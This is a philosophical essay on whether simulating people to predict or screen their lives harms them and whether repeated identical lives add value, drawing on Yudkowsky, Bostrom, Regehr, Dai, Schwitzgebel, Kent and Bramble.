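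The 2012 post *Computation Hazards* widened Yudkowsky's worry to the harms that very large computations might cause simply by running. Bostrom discussed the problem as "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives his example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. He thought that whether it is wrong to create such people would depend a lot on how good their experiences were.

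Some members of the reading group doubted that mind crime belongs with the chapter's other disasters, which involve human extinction. One pointed out that people outside the computer could carry on as before. Another would count an AI as a qualified success if it stopped running such simulations once it was mature enough to see that its own values forbade them, because the later benefits would be so much larger than the harm. This judgement concerns the size of the harm, and the simulated people would still have just as much reason to complain.

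### A test that must never clear a person

Yudkowsky wanted a way to tell which models are safe to run. He calls it a nonperson predicate. It is a test $N$ that gives each program $\pi$ a 0 or a 1 and obeys a single rule:

$$\text{if } \pi \text{ is a person, then } N(\pi) = 1.$$

A program that gets a 0 is therefore safe to run, but a 1 is inconclusive because the test may also give a 1 to harmless programs. Allowing such errors makes the task easier than explaining consciousness, at least in principle. Someone might know that a pocket calculator is not a person without knowing what makes a person conscious. Several tests can also be combined, and a program is safe to run if any one of them gives it a 0.

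A test that returns 1 for everything obeys the rule but is useless. The hard part is to clear models that predict people well, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test that did anything substantial. Arbital explains that broad permissions are risky because a rule that cleared every model of gravity would also clear an enormous system of orbiting bodies arranged to work as a computer, which could run a person. Banning the obvious ways of modelling people may not help either, because an AI looking for the next best way might find one that creates a mind in a form nobody had thought of.

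Butnaru added in a comment that the test must not create a person while it examines a program. If the operator runs Alice for an hour and then asks whether she feels conscious, the operator may already have created a person. She could check the test with a second test, but then she would need a third to check the second, and so on. To avoid this, she needs a first test so simple that she can see it is harmless. She might clear every program that uses less than a kilobyte of memory, for example, but few programs that small could tell her much about Alice.

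For the same reason, she can't just ask a powerful AI to solve the problem. When a reader suggested this to Yudkowsky, he replied that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

Another reader distinguished running a model from reasoning about its abstract properties, and thought an AI could be allowed to do the second but not the first. Anyone can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even without adding up every pair. In the same way, Alice's operator might prove, from the rule that governs Alice's brain, that the signals responsible for severe pain can never exceed a certain level. Without calculating a moment of any life the program could produce, she would know that none of them would include agony, though she would not know whether Alice's life would be lonely.

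### Knowing that a burn will hurt

People know from earlier burns that burning a hand hurts, and they can use that knowledge without hurting anyone again. Alice's operator can make a rough prediction in the same way. If a hundred simulated people with a certain untreated illness all had miserable lives, and Alice's starting state includes the illness, the operator can expect a negative figure without calculating any state of Alice's mind. This adds no suffering unless somebody created those hundred people to gather the data, in which case their misery is part of the harm done in making the forecast.

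The operator might also imagine Alice lying ill, and *Mental Models Of People Can Be People* argues that even imagination can create a moral patient. Its author, a former fiction writer, tracked each character's emotions, beliefs and a little of what the character saw and heard, then let intuition decide what the character would do. Such characters have limited senses and skip over long stretches of time, but the author points out that blind people are people, and so would be a simulated person whose computer sometimes jumped ahead. The author could find nothing else that characters lack, so concludes that good novelists probably create and destroy people quite often, and has stopped imagining people in such detail.

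One commenter objects that a human brain doesn't have the resources for a second stream of experience. This commenter says that the anger they feel when imagining an angry character is their own, and concludes that a suffering character and its author are one sufferer. The commenter compares the author to a robot that carries ten stored personalities in a backpack but can run only one at a time. Another commenter argues that an author whose character had really been in excruciating pain would remember something like it, and most authors have no such memory.

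The post's author replies with a case in which memory would be no guide. Suppose a drug improved someone's memory so much that she could simulate a human, molecule by molecule, by mental arithmetic. The simulated human might be in agony while she felt only the effort of the sums. So if computationalism is true, one mind could contain another's pain without feeling it. But she calculates every molecule, while a novelist may do little more than note that the heroine's leg hurts and work out what the heroine would say. The more a character resembles a set of notes, the less reason there is to think anyone is in pain. An operator's forecast can consist entirely of notes.

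### Finding out by running

A rough forecast won't always be enough. Whether Alice's life is worth +10 or −10 may depend on a chance meeting when she is thirty, which the operator can't predict from general knowledge about people like her. Suppose the operator can find out only by calculating her whole life. By the time the operator learns that it is worth −10, Alice has already suffered, and cancelling the "first run" only prevents the same life from being computed again.

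In a discussion of free will under Yudkowsky's post, a reader imagines a godlike being who fixes everybody's life story in advance. To do so, the being would have to model people so well that the models were themselves people, living lives that nobody had planned. If calculating a life in full is the only way to predict it in detail, then nobody knows in detail how Alice's life will go the first time she lives it, either.

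This limits what screening can achieve. Suppose there are ten possible lives, each of a different person, nine worth +50 and one worth −100. For each policy, the table shows the total value of the lives the computer produces and the value of the bad life alone, which is what matters if only bad lives count. Neither figure includes whatever the replays are worth.

| Policy | All lives | Bad life only |
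|---|---|---|
| Leave the machine off | 0 | 0 |
| Start all ten without checking | 350 | −100 |
| Calculate all ten in full, then "start" the nine good ones | 350 | −100 |
| Pick out the nine good ones by a reliable forecast in outline, then start them | 450 | 0 |

Screening by full calculation is no better than starting everyone. On the total view, it is still much better than doing nothing, because the screening itself produces nine good lives. On the asymmetry, it is worse than leaving the machine off, because it causes the suffering that the operator wanted to avoid, even though she believes she is being careful.

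Stopping each calculation at the first sign of misery would help with some lives, but not with one that goes well for sixty years and then ends in sudden agony. The operator discovers the agony by calculating it. She can return to a saved state from the day before and change what happens next, but this does not undo what Alice went through in the first version.

Stopping a simulation early may also wrong the person whose life it ends. Arbital describes stopping and erasing a conscious program as murder. One of Yudkowsky's readers asks why it would be cruel to destroy a model painlessly when it would not otherwise have existed. Another answers that the same argument would allow parents to kill their children painlessly. The first reader accepts this implication, which most people will see as a good reason to reject the argument. So an operator who discards candidates halfway through should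 count the lives this ends as well as the pain it prevents.

A computer might even produce suffering that never appears in the final record of Alice's life. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr describes Time Warp, a technique that spreads a simulation over many processors. Each processor runs ahead without waiting for its neighbours, on the assumption that they will send nothing that changes events. If a late message arrives, the processor goes back to the simulated time of the message and restarts from there. Time Warp guarantees the same final answer as a slower simulation, but along the way a simulated person could be injured twice, or could die, come back to life when the processor goes back, and then survive.

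Regehr asks whether the abandoned stretches count as real experiences. On the causal view they should, since the computer calculated each of their states from the one before, as it did for the stretches it kept. The software could then produce an hour of agony, discard it, and still leave a final record worth +10.

### Skipping the steps

One of Regehr's readers, citing Stephen Wolfram, says that the operator cannot always learn how Alice's life goes without calculating all of it. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their later states much faster than computing each step in turn. If Alice's program is one of these, predicting her life in detail will take about as much work as running the program.

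Even if predicting Alice's life takes as many steps as simulating it, the prediction might not hurt her, because two calculations can be equally long without having the same parts. Some questions about her life may also be easier to answer than others. Nobody can follow each molecule of air in a room, but anyone can predict that lighting a stove will warm it. The operator only needs to know whether Alice's total is positive or negative, and some starting states may determine that even if the details are irreducible.

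Even systems that can carry out any computation sometimes allow shortcuts. Regehr's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, so it could run Alice if any computer can.

An algorithm called Hashlife can advance parts of the grid by many steps at once. It works because no influence travels faster than one cell per step. In a block 16 cells wide, the central 8-by-8 square is four cells from every edge, so nothing outside the block can affect that square during the next four steps. In general, a block $2^k$ cells wide determines its central square, $2^{k-1}$ cells wide, for the next $2^{k-2}$ steps. Hashlife computes the result once and stores it. Whenever the same block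 reappears anywhere on the grid, Hashlife retrieves the stored result and skips the steps between. Different parts of the grid can therefore be at different time steps.

Regehr suggests that people living on the grid could not feel any of this, because the rules of their world have not changed. He then imagines a simulated universe that is bound to run down to a known final state. A programmer could replace its first state with its last in a single step, which Regehr says differs from Hashlife only in degree. It seems that either Hashlife is not a proper way to simulate conscious beings, or nobody needs to run the simulation at all.

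The argument moves too quickly from what people on the grid could notice to what they experience. If Hashlife skipped an hour of Alice's pain, the state at the end of the hour would still include her memories of it, so she would say it had hurt whether or not it had. The difference of degree may also matter a great deal. Hashlife must compute a block's future the first time the block appears, and it saves the most computation where the grid is repetitive. A large block containing Alice's whole brain would rarely recur exactly, so the program would still have to compute much of her life and would take the rest from a lookup table.

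Jumping straight to the final state skips everything before it, but it is useless for screening because, as another of Regehr's readers points out, it gives no information about what happened in between. If the universe ends in the same cold uniformity either way, its final state doesn't show whether Alice's life was worth +10 or −10.

Regehr prefers the idea that every world mathematics can describe already exists, and that simulations only let us view some of them. Alice would then live both of her lives whatever the operator did. One reader objects that this leaves the original question unanswered. The reader argues that if someone punches Regehr in the face, saying that all possible painful punches exist somewhere doesn't tell us whether this one hurt.

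### Solving the equations all at once

Aguirre's djinn has a more powerful shortcut than Hashlife. In quantum physics, the state $\psi$ of the enemy and his surroundings at any time $t$ is a sum of simple parts:

$$\psi(t) = \sum_k c_k\, e^{-iE_k t/\hbar}\, \phi_k.$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a state with a definite energy $E_k$, $c_k$ is the complex number that gives that state's initial weight, and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. Over time, each weight only rotates at its own steady rate. Finding the energies and their states, which is called diagonalising a matrix, takes an enormous amount of work. But once the djinn has done it, he can calculate the enemy's state at any time $t$ directly.

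The djinn can now choose how many moments to calculate, and he worries about what follows. If he calculates a tenth of them, does the man suffer a tenth as much? Does calculating a single moment in which the man remembers suffering count as making him suffer? The suffering might instead have arisen during the diagonalisation, or already have been there two steps before it ended. Since the diagonalisation only describes the same physics in a different way, perhaps choosing the starting state and the law was enough to create the suffering.

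There is good reason to doubt that the diagonalisation creates the suffering, because the energies and their states depend on the physical law and not on the man's initial state. They would be the same for a version of him who spends his life in bliss, so calculating them has no more to do with his agony than with his happiness. Only the weights $c_k$ are specific to this man, and they describe his initial state, before anything has happened to him.

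The later calculations produce the man's painful states, but the djinn computes each one from the weights, not from the state before it. If experience requires one state to produce the next, these states resemble a playback, and the man feels nothing. Unlike a playback, they need no earlier run, so on this view the djinn has what Alice's operator wants, which is complete knowledge of a bad life that nobody has lived. If a sequence of states is enough for experience, the djinn still has to worry about how many moments make a sequence.

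*The Cacophony Hypothesis* suggests a test that supports the opposite conclusion. A real computation of a friend's mind should make it easier to learn facts about her, such as her favourite ice cream. Someone could interpret a pebble's states as the same computation, but only after working out the friend's states separately, so the pebble doesn't make those facts easier to learn. The djinn's method is more like the real computation, since he learns facts about his enemy that nobody had worked out before. The test is good at excluding pebbles but less convincing as a sign of experience, because medical knowledge also makes it easier to learn that a patient will be in pain.

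No operator could use the djinn's method, because the number of dimensions in his calculation has more than $10^{29}$ digits and he relies on a magical substance that performs infinitely many computations in a finite time. The case still shows that predicting a life in detail and running it need not be the same calculation.

### Hiding a person among rocks

A 2016 post, *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, argues in a different way that no sensible moral line separates predictions from harms. In its thought experiment, someone takes a complete snapshot of a person and her surroundings to decide how to treat her. One option, which they are very unlikely to choose, is to torture her for an hour. To evaluate each option, they change the snapshot to include it, simulate the next hour, reduce the result to a single 32-bit number, and delete everything else. Many people would say that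 simulating the torture is wrong, however little of the simulation is kept.

The author then proposes to get the same number as follows:

1. Take a second snapshot, $R$, of a place that contains only rocks.
2. Add the two snapshots together, number by number, to get $X = A(S) + R$, which no longer looks like a description of anything.
3. Simulate an hour of the rocks alone, and an hour of $X$.
4. Subtract the first result from the second, and evaluate what is left.

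Write $G$ for the operation that moves a snapshot forward by an hour. The post assumes that $G$ is linear, so that

$$G(A(S) + R) - G(R) = G(A(S)).$$

The answer is the same as before, even though the author has apparently simulated only rocks and garbage. If the first procedure is wrong and the second is not, the difference seems to lie only in how the records are kept.

Several readers deny that $X$ is garbage. Subtracting the rocks at any moment would recover the tortured person's state at that moment, so the second procedure contains everything in the first. Quantum physics is linear in the required way, and there the procedure amounts to simulating two worlds side by side. This objection seems right, and it fits the causal view, because each of the person's states still determines the next and the rocks don't affect her. The trick hides her from someone reading the computer's memory,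 but the computer still calculates her life, whereas the djinn's method replaces that calculation with a different one.

The author also challenged readers to say where consciousness would begin if a simulation that clearly contains none, such as a plain chequered pattern, were changed by tiny steps into the torture simulation. A commenter called hairyfigment answered that consciousness comes in degrees, as everyone experiences when falling asleep. The author accepted this, withdrew the argument, and marked the post as solved and invalid.

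Another objection is that a method that looks only at the final state can't measure how bad an action is. Two courses of events might lead to exactly the same final state, one through an hour of torture and the other not, and they would not be equally good. A method that avoided simulating the torture would therefore miss what makes the action bad. The author agreed that what happens along the way matters, and came to think that nobody can learn how the world looks after torture without producing information that approximates a simulation of the torture. But the author added that this information can be "arbitrarily diluted", which reduces its moral weight in proportion.

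The claim about dilution is hard to believe. If adding rocks to the calculation made a person's pain matter less, torturing someone among rocks would seem to do less harm. Degrees of consciousness don't support the claim either, because drowsiness changes a person's mind and adding rocks does not.

The point about the middle is sound, but it doesn't prove that the operator must calculate every state to learn what Alice's life is worth. That value is the sum of what each stage is worth to her, and the operator may learn little about it from the last state if Alice has forgotten the worst parts. So the operator needs to know something about every stage, but a forecast without much detail may be enough for a stage that consists of a year of untreated illness.

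## Whether repeating a life adds value: Dai, Schwitzgebel and Kent, from 2009

An operator who calculates Alice's whole life to see whether it is worth living, and then starts her official "first run", has computed the same life twice. Even if both computations give Alice real experiences and, as Duplication implies, the second set is additional to the first, the second life might still be worth less than the first, or nothing.

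### A hundred copies of the world

In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* (2009), Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, imagines that all of humanity lives in a simulation. A hundred identical copies of it are running on separate machines. They are deterministic, do not communicate, and have stayed perfectly in step. The organisation that maintains the machines has almost run out of money and has two options:

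- **A.** Keep one copy going until the end of the universe and shut down the other 99.
- **B.** Stake the remaining money on a fair bet at 99 to 1. If the organisation wins, it can keep all 100 copies going. If it loses, it must shut down every one.

A powerful being lets the inhabitants choose between two options, and because the copies are identical, they all choose the same way. Option A leaves one copy. Option B has a 1% chance of leaving 100 copies and a 99% chance of leaving none, so it also leaves one copy on average. The organisation values each copy separately and adds up the values, so it is indifferent between the two. Dai prefers A, and as far as Dai could tell, so did most of the readers who commented.

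Dai's explanation is that extra copies of a person add little value, so destroying some of them loses little as long as one survives. The same intuition makes a universe that an AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind seem like a poor result. But this intuition conflicts with utilitarianism, which values each individual independently and then adds up those values.

One reader offers a different explanation, that cautious people prefer a certain amount of anything to a 1% chance of a hundred times as much. Another replies that this caution needs explaining too. People avoid gambling with money because the first $100 they own is worth more to them than the last. If the same is true of copies, later copies are worth less than the first, which is Dai's claim.

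Some people dislike risk for its own sake, though, even when every unit counts the same. We could separate the two explanations by making the simulated world miserable, worth −10 per copy. Option A then guarantees −10, while B carries a 1% chance of −1,000. Someone who dislikes risk will still choose A, to avoid the small chance of a large loss. But someone who thinks identical copies add nothing should choose B, because it gives a 99% chance of no misery, and in the remaining 1% the misery counts only once.

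A slight preference for A in the original case is weak evidence anyway, because the options are otherwise exactly level. As one reader points out, any particular copy has a 1% chance of surviving either way, and A also guarantees that some copy survives. Even a person who is 99% sure that this guarantee is worthless may as well take it, since it costs nothing. It would be more revealing to improve the odds. Let $V(n)$ be the value of $n$ identical copies and $p$ the chance of winning the bet. Leaving risk aversion aside, B is better when

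$$p \times V(100) > V(1).$$

If every copy adds as much value as the first, B is better whenever $p$ is above 1%, but if extra copies add nothing, B is never better. Someone who switches to B at 50% values a hundred copies twice as much as one.

Some of the preference for A may come from not wanting to lose the world permanently, since nobody could restart the simulation once all 100 copies were gone. One reader therefore suggests assuming that the organisation can cheaply archive the data whatever happens.

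One reader, who came to the discussion thirteen years late, finds A, the certain killing of 99 beings, far more horrible than B, a gamble that might kill or save all 100. This reader thinks A is selfish, because every copy secretly hopes to be the survivor. That reaction makes sense only if each copy has something of its own to lose. Another reader defends indifference between A and B, and asks us to imagine that somebody richer is running 50 more copies whose future is secure. The gamble then looks more reasonable, because the survival of our world is no longer at stake. Yet the same reader thinks it would still be worse to switch off all 100 copies and spend the money on having a good time, even if copies of us survive elsewhere, which would not be true if extra copies added nothing.

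Dai saw that the intuition has implausible consequences if we apply it everywhere. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If one copy's death hardly matters while another lives on, people should hardly mind dying as long as they survive in another branch. But they do mind, and Dai had no theory of why copies in other branches should comfort us less than copies on another machine.

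*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes a related conflict with the view that copying a painful experience adds no pain because the number of physical copies is not well defined. In a rough approximation of the many-worlds interpretation, one outcome is twice as likely as another because twice as many otherwise identical copies of a person experience it. Someone who ignores the number of copies would then have no reason to care more about the more likely outcome.

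In November 2025, Dai included utilitarianism in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he had tried to make clearer to other people. The list links to the 2009 post but adds no new argument about copies.

### A universe that happens twice

Nietzsche imagined a demon who tells someone that they will have to live their life innumerable times more, with nothing new in it. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) uses the demon to ask what repetition is worth. He compares a universe that happens only once with one that happens twice in exactly the same way and one that repeats forever. He describes four views, which we can apply to Alice. Let $v$ be the value of one run of her life and $V(n)$ the value of $n$ identical runs.

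- Linear value: every run counts fully, so $V(n) = nv$.
- Equal value: nothing after the first run counts, so $V(n) = v$.
- Diminishing returns: every further run adds something, but less than a full $v$. If each adds half as much as the one before, $V(n) = v\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^{n-1}}\right)$.
- Loss of value: a second run makes the total lower than $v$.

For Alice's +10 life, the first three give these totals:

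| Runs | Linear value | Equal value | Diminishing returns (halving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 19.98 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | just under 20 |

Halving limits the total to 20, but some diminishing rules set no limit. If the second run adds a half of $v$, the third a third and the fourth a quarter, and so on, then ten runs are worth about 29 and a hundred about 52, and the total keeps growing without limit. So someone who thinks each repetition is worth less than the last may still have to say that endless repetition is infinitely good.

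The idea that duplication reduces value might seem to fit the way people treat works of art. The *Mona Lisa* would be worth less if there were two, and if there were a billion, each would be worth very little. Schwitzgebel wonders whether this is only a habit of thinking about prices, which depend on scarcity.

Schwitzgebel argues against both equal value and loss of value by imagining a goldfish with a thirty-second memory, as goldfish are popularly but falsely believed to have. It swims around a ring-shaped pool every two minutes, passing the same reeds and stones and greeting the same fish as a stranger. Every lap is identical, and the goldfish enjoys each one. If someone stopped it and explained the situation, it would not conclude that another lap was pointless. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be right to want to continue, and that stopping it would harm it, however many laps it had already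 swum. He allows that later laps may make the first less special. As long as this loss is smaller than what the goldfish gains by swimming on, diminishing returns is the correct view.

The goldfish example strongly supports the view that repeated pleasures are good for a creature that is there to enjoy them, but it less clearly supports restarting Alice. The fish exists between laps and wants to see what is round the bend, whereas no one is left after Alice's first run to want a second. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can agree that it would be wrong to stop the goldfish, or to stop Alice halfway through a recomputation, and still see no reason to start another run.

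### Kent's four options

Kent gives the most detailed treatment of repeated lives. He considers a choice in which creating people is not the issue. $N$ people aged 21 are dying of a disease that has spared their brains, and there is just time to scan them. They are equally admirable and would have equally good lives as emulations. An operator can run the life of one of them, Alice, $N$ times, or run all $N$ people's lives once each. Either way, the operator can run the lives in parallel on separate computers or in series. No run of Alice has any memory or awareness of the others.

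Kent finds no good reason to care whether the lives run in parallel or in series. A catastrophe might destroy the computer before a long series finished, but he assumes this cannot happen. People may also care less about future generations because they have less in common with them, but an emulation that starts in a thousand years would begin with the same memories and attitudes as one that starts today.

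The choice between one person and many is harder because the operator must take a position on how much value repetition adds. If each life is worth $V$, both options are worth $NV$, and repeating Alice is cheaper because she needs only one scan. Suppose a scan costs 10, a run costs 1, and the operator has 110 to spend. She can scan Alice and run her 100 times, or scan ten people and run each once. With $V = 10$, running ten different people is worth 100. Running Alice 100 times is worth 1,000 on the linear rule, just under 20 if each run adds half as much as the last, and 10 if only the first counts.

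Kent calls the view that identical repeats add no value replication futility. One possible reason for holding it is that once Alice's life is part of the history of the universe, repeating it adds nothing, even for Alice. Kent points out that someone can believe this while accepting that every run contains real and separate experiences. So replication futility does not depend on Unification, though Unification would lead to it more directly.

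Futility shares one of Unification's worst problems, however. If repeats add nothing wherever they happen, and the universe is infinite and full of near-duplicates, as Schwitzgebel thinks plausible, then even Alice's first run adds nothing, and neither does the birth of any child. Dai suggested in a comment that the intuition about copies applies only to those fairly near one another. Ordinary births would then still add value, but an operator could also make Alice's second run valuable by sending the computer far enough away.

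Replication inferiority is the weaker claim that $N$ runs of Alice are worth less than $N$ different lives. Kent recognises that tiring of repetition, which is why people get less out of an eleventh orange than the first, cannot explain this, since we cannot tire of Alices we never meet and Alice cannot tire of a life she does not remember. He still finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting, and a less good thing to have created, than one with a billion different people. He also says he might be happy to be promised an extra year of emulated life, but a further promise to replicate the same year in separate emulations would add little to his gratitude.

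A reader of Dai's post describes a similar case, in which an AI goes to the cinema. A ticket costs 10, and seeing the film is worth 100 to the AI. For 1,000, the cinema's owner will make ten thousand copies of the AI, show each of them the film, and then merge them into one. If every viewing counts, this offer is worth $10{,}000 \times 100 - 1{,}000 = 999{,}000$, compared with 90 for the ordinary ticket. The reader thinks a sane AI would refuse, and most people would probably agree. But both this case and Kent's extra year concern what someone has reason to want for himself. A person may reasonably not care how many copies of him enjoy a film, just as he may not care how many strangers do, but it doesn't follow that their enjoyment has no value.

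Kent also mentions a sense of cosmic justice. It seems unfair to give Alice $N$ lives and the other dying people none, when each of them could have had one. This unfairness would be a reason to simulate different people even if every repeat were worth as much to Alice as her first run. But it would count equally against giving her $N$ different lives, so it isn't really an objection to repetition. It also disappears if Alice is the only person the operator can scan. And it is doubtful that Alice gets more than her share, since each run experiences only one life's worth of happiness.

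Another reader of Dai's post has a more practical worry about fairness. If every copy had its own moral weight and vote, people could increase their influence by copying themselves. The reader proposes that all copies of a person share one vote and one person's moral weight. This rule is sensible for elections but bad for medical care, because if a patient in agony copied herself, her own agony would have only half its former claim on the doctor.

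### Parfit's two survivors

Kent looks for support in Parfit's discussion of people who divide in two. In one of Parfit's cases, surgeons put the halves of a man's brain into two different bodies. In another, a machine scans and destroys a man, then builds a replica of him in each of two places. Both of the resulting people remember his life and have his character, so they seem to have equally good claims to be him. Parfit thinks the man is neither of them, but he denies that division is as bad as death ("Two does not equal zero"), because the man's relation to each of the two contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.

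Kent asks whether Parfit thought two continuations of a life were worth no more than one. Parfit concludes that division is about as good as ordinary survival, slightly better for some people and slightly worse for others, though he says that someone might think it better because it doubles the years to be lived. This suggests that Parfit leaned towards replication futility, at least as an approximation. Kent notes that Parfit's words allow other readings and never explain why the extra years matter so little.

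The passage gives futility less support than this suggests. Parfit's two survivors live in the same world, where they can meet each other. They have different experiences from the first day, and their lives could diverge widely. If the second life added almost nothing, repetition could not be the reason. Parfit was also asking how the man should regard his own prospects. Dividing can leave him no better off even though it adds a whole happy life to the world, just as having a child can leave a woman no better off.

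### Lives that are nearly the same

Kent also considers repeated runs that are not quite identical. In one run of Alice's life, a point in her visual field is briefly a slightly different shade once or twice, with no further effects. Kent argues that such a difference could hardly matter. If a perfect repeat adds nothing, then a repeat with a tiny glitch can add very little, and the same goes for a repeat in which red things always look slightly different to her. Futility therefore needs to extend, approximately, to nearly identical lives. This gives Futility an advantage over Unification, on which the smallest difference produces a wholly separate experience.

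The extension matters because anyone who tries to maximise the number of good lives will exploit a rule that excludes only exact repeats. Kent imagines an AI that tries to run as many happy emulations as it can in the part of the universe it can reach. If repeats count, it will find the happy life that takes the least computing and run it everywhere. If its designers exclude exact repeats, it will run a vast number of trivial variations on that life instead.

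To prevent this, the designers would have to define similarity. Kent asks whether there could be a distance $d(L, L')$ between any two lives such that

$$d(L, L') < \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |V(L) - V(L')| < \delta(\epsilon),$$

where $\delta$ is a continuous function with $\delta(0) = 0$. In words, lives that are close enough together have nearly the same value. This is not yet a rule about repetition, because two completely different lives can also have the same value. The designers would need a further function, $V(L_1, \dots, L_N)$, that gives the value of a whole collection of lives and depends on the distances between them. For two lives worth 10 each, for example, the total might be

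$$V(L_1, L_2) = 10 + 10 \times \min\left(\frac{d(L_1, L_2)}{D},\, 1\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance beyond which lives count as fully different. An exact repeat then adds nothing, a life at half that distance adds 5, and a wholly different life adds 10.

Any such rule will affect ordinary populations if they grow large enough. Kent points out that if the space of possible lives is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of regions can cover it, however small the regions are, then for any distance $\epsilon > 0$, a large enough population must include two lives less than $\epsilon$ apart. For example, suppose that lives differ in a single quality, measured from 0 to 1, and that $\epsilon$ is 0.1. If we divide the scale into 11 equal intervals, each is about 0.09 wide. Among any 12 lives, at least two must fall in the same interval, so they are less than 0.1 apart.

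Real lives differ in many ways. With 100 independent qualities, and distance defined as the largest difference in any one of them, the same method gives $11^{100}$ boxes, or about $10^{104}$. In a population smaller than that, every life could have its own box. Kent accepts that the necessary number may exceed the number of people who could ever live in the reachable universe, and that a compact space may be the wrong model. But he thinks neither is obvious, particularly if later generations consist largely of emulations copied from a few originals.

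Kent is much more cautious about people who are alive now. He quotes Malvina Reynolds's "Little Boxes", a song that makes fun of doctors, lawyers and executives who all come out the same. He likes the song, but says that anyone happy to apply futility to such people should think about applying it to other groups, including their own. He recommends treating the distance between any two existing human lives as infinite for all practical purposes, and warns that other measures could become thinly disguised attempts to dehumanise groups that somebody dislikes. He is less sure about other animals. One worker ant's life may be much like another's, and he raises the same question about cows, sheep and flatworms.

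The replies to Dai raised a further reason for caution. One reader suggested that the ten-billionth human might be worth less than the last spotted owl, because humans are so similar. Another asked how anyone would pick out the ten-billionth human, and whether by lottery. If two lives are alike, each resembles the other equally, so nothing makes one the original and the other the repeat. A rule that discounts repeats can lower the value of the pair, but a doctor couldn't use it to decide which of two such patients matters less.

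Discounting similar lives also affects older puzzles in population ethics. Lives barely worth living might all be drab in much the same way. If so, an enormous number of them might add up to less than the total view implies, which would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But the discount doesn't help with Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary creature that gets so much more out of every resource than anyone else that utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. Kent notes that a preference for variety strengthens the monster's claim, because it is unique and ordinary people resemble one another.

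### Repeated joy and repeated pain

Kent assumes throughout that the lives are good, but if repeated joy counts for less, repeated pain may too. If Alice's life is worth −10 instead of 10, ten runs of it are worth −100, −10 or −19.98 under the rules in the table. If only the first run counts, an operator who has already run that life once has no reason, for Alice's sake, to avoid running it nine more times. Under the halving rule the operator has some reason, but the nine further runs together lower the total by only 9.98, slightly less than the 10 from the first run.

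Whether the discount on repeated good lives also applies to repeated bad ones depends on the reason for it. If a second happy run adds nothing because Alice's life is already part of the history of the universe, then a second miserable run adds nothing either. If the reason is that a billion identical Alices are less interesting than a billion different people, there is no reason to extend the discount to pain, because variety doesn't make suffering any better. If the reason is that giving Alice all the good lives is unjust, then giving her all the bad ones is also unjust, and ten bad runs of Alice would be worse than one bad run each for ten people.

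Unlike most people, Bramble accepts in *Passé Pains* that pain which merely repeats earlier pain is not bad in itself. He begins with people who feel pain and don't mind it, such as regular blood donors and seasoned travellers on a bumpy flight. He suggests they don't mind because they have realised, perhaps without putting it into words, that such pains no longer make their lives worse. On his view, a person is harmed by having some pain of a given kind in her life as a whole. Another instance that feels exactly the same adds no harm, except through its effects, such as despair or an inability to concentrate. He says the same of pleasures, since otherwise we could make any life extraordinarily good by extending it with one pleasure repeated over and over.

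Bramble expects the objection that more pain is surely worse, and replies that people who make it are probably imagining pain that deepens or brings on despair. The suffering of animals in a factory farm, for example, probably gets worse over time. He is right to be wary of the intuition, but the blood donors are a poor guide to Alice because they are used to the needle. In a recomputation, Alice is as terrified as she was the first time, because she has no memory of having been through the agony before. Bramble is also concerned with what adds to the harm in one person's life, so his view discounts Alice's second run only if both runs belong to the same life.

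*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) presents a dilemma for his account of well-being. Either the account treats pleasure and pain differently, which is deeply implausible and leads to implausible advice about how to maximise well-being, or it implies that a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. The second result might arise for two people who have already felt every kind of pleasure and pain, if one then has endless repeated bliss and the other endless repeated torment. If repetition makes a life neither better nor worse, neither person has a better future.

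The goldfish example supports the same criticism. If each lap of the pool were agony, the fish would want to stop every time, and having already swum the same lap a thousand times would be no comfort. Bostrom's intuition about torturing copied brains is another reason to count every painful run in full. Some of Dai's readers reject that intuition, but the one who argues this at most length regards two synchronised copies as one individual in two places, and so disagrees about how many sufferers there are. If each run contains a separate agony, it is hard to see why the second should matter less.

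One could therefore discount only good repeats. Ten runs of Alice's +10 life would be worth 10, or just under 20, depending on the discount, while ten runs of her −10 life would be worth −100. But most lives contain both joy and pain. If a run contains +30 of happiness and −20 of agony, and repeated happiness adds nothing while repeated agony counts in full, then one run is worth +10, two are worth $30 - 40 = -10$, and ten are worth $30 - 200 = -170$. Repeating a life worth living would then be terrible, although every Alice who lived it might be glad that she had. Applying the discount to whole lives avoids this, because each run is good overall. Repeats then add nothing to the total, even though each contains the full agony again, along with enough happiness to make up for it.

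The other possibility is to count every run in full, good or bad, and to treat variety as a separate good. Suppose each different good life adds a bonus of 5 to the world, beyond its worth to the person living it, and bad lives add no bonus. Ten runs of Alice's +10 life are then worth $100 + 5 = 105$, compared with $100 + 50 = 150$ for ten different people. Ten −10 lives are worth −100, whether they are identical or different. This implies Kent's replication inferiority and is consistent with Bostrom's intuition. It also explains Dai's preference for A. If each copy of the simulated world is worth 10 to its inhabitants, and the existence of such a world adds another 5 however many copies are run, then A is worth 15 and B is worth $0.01 \times (1{,}000 + 5) = 10.05$.

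A fixed bonus for variety does not give Kent replication futility, though, and it doesn't stop his AI from filling the universe with Alices. The bonus soon becomes trivial beside the value of the runs, so if a repeat takes far fewer resources than a new life, the AI will still choose repeats. The designers could raise the bonus from 5 to 5,000, but then a new life worth +10 would count for more than 500 repeats of equally happy lives, even though each of those 500 Alices would enjoy her life as much as the newcomer.

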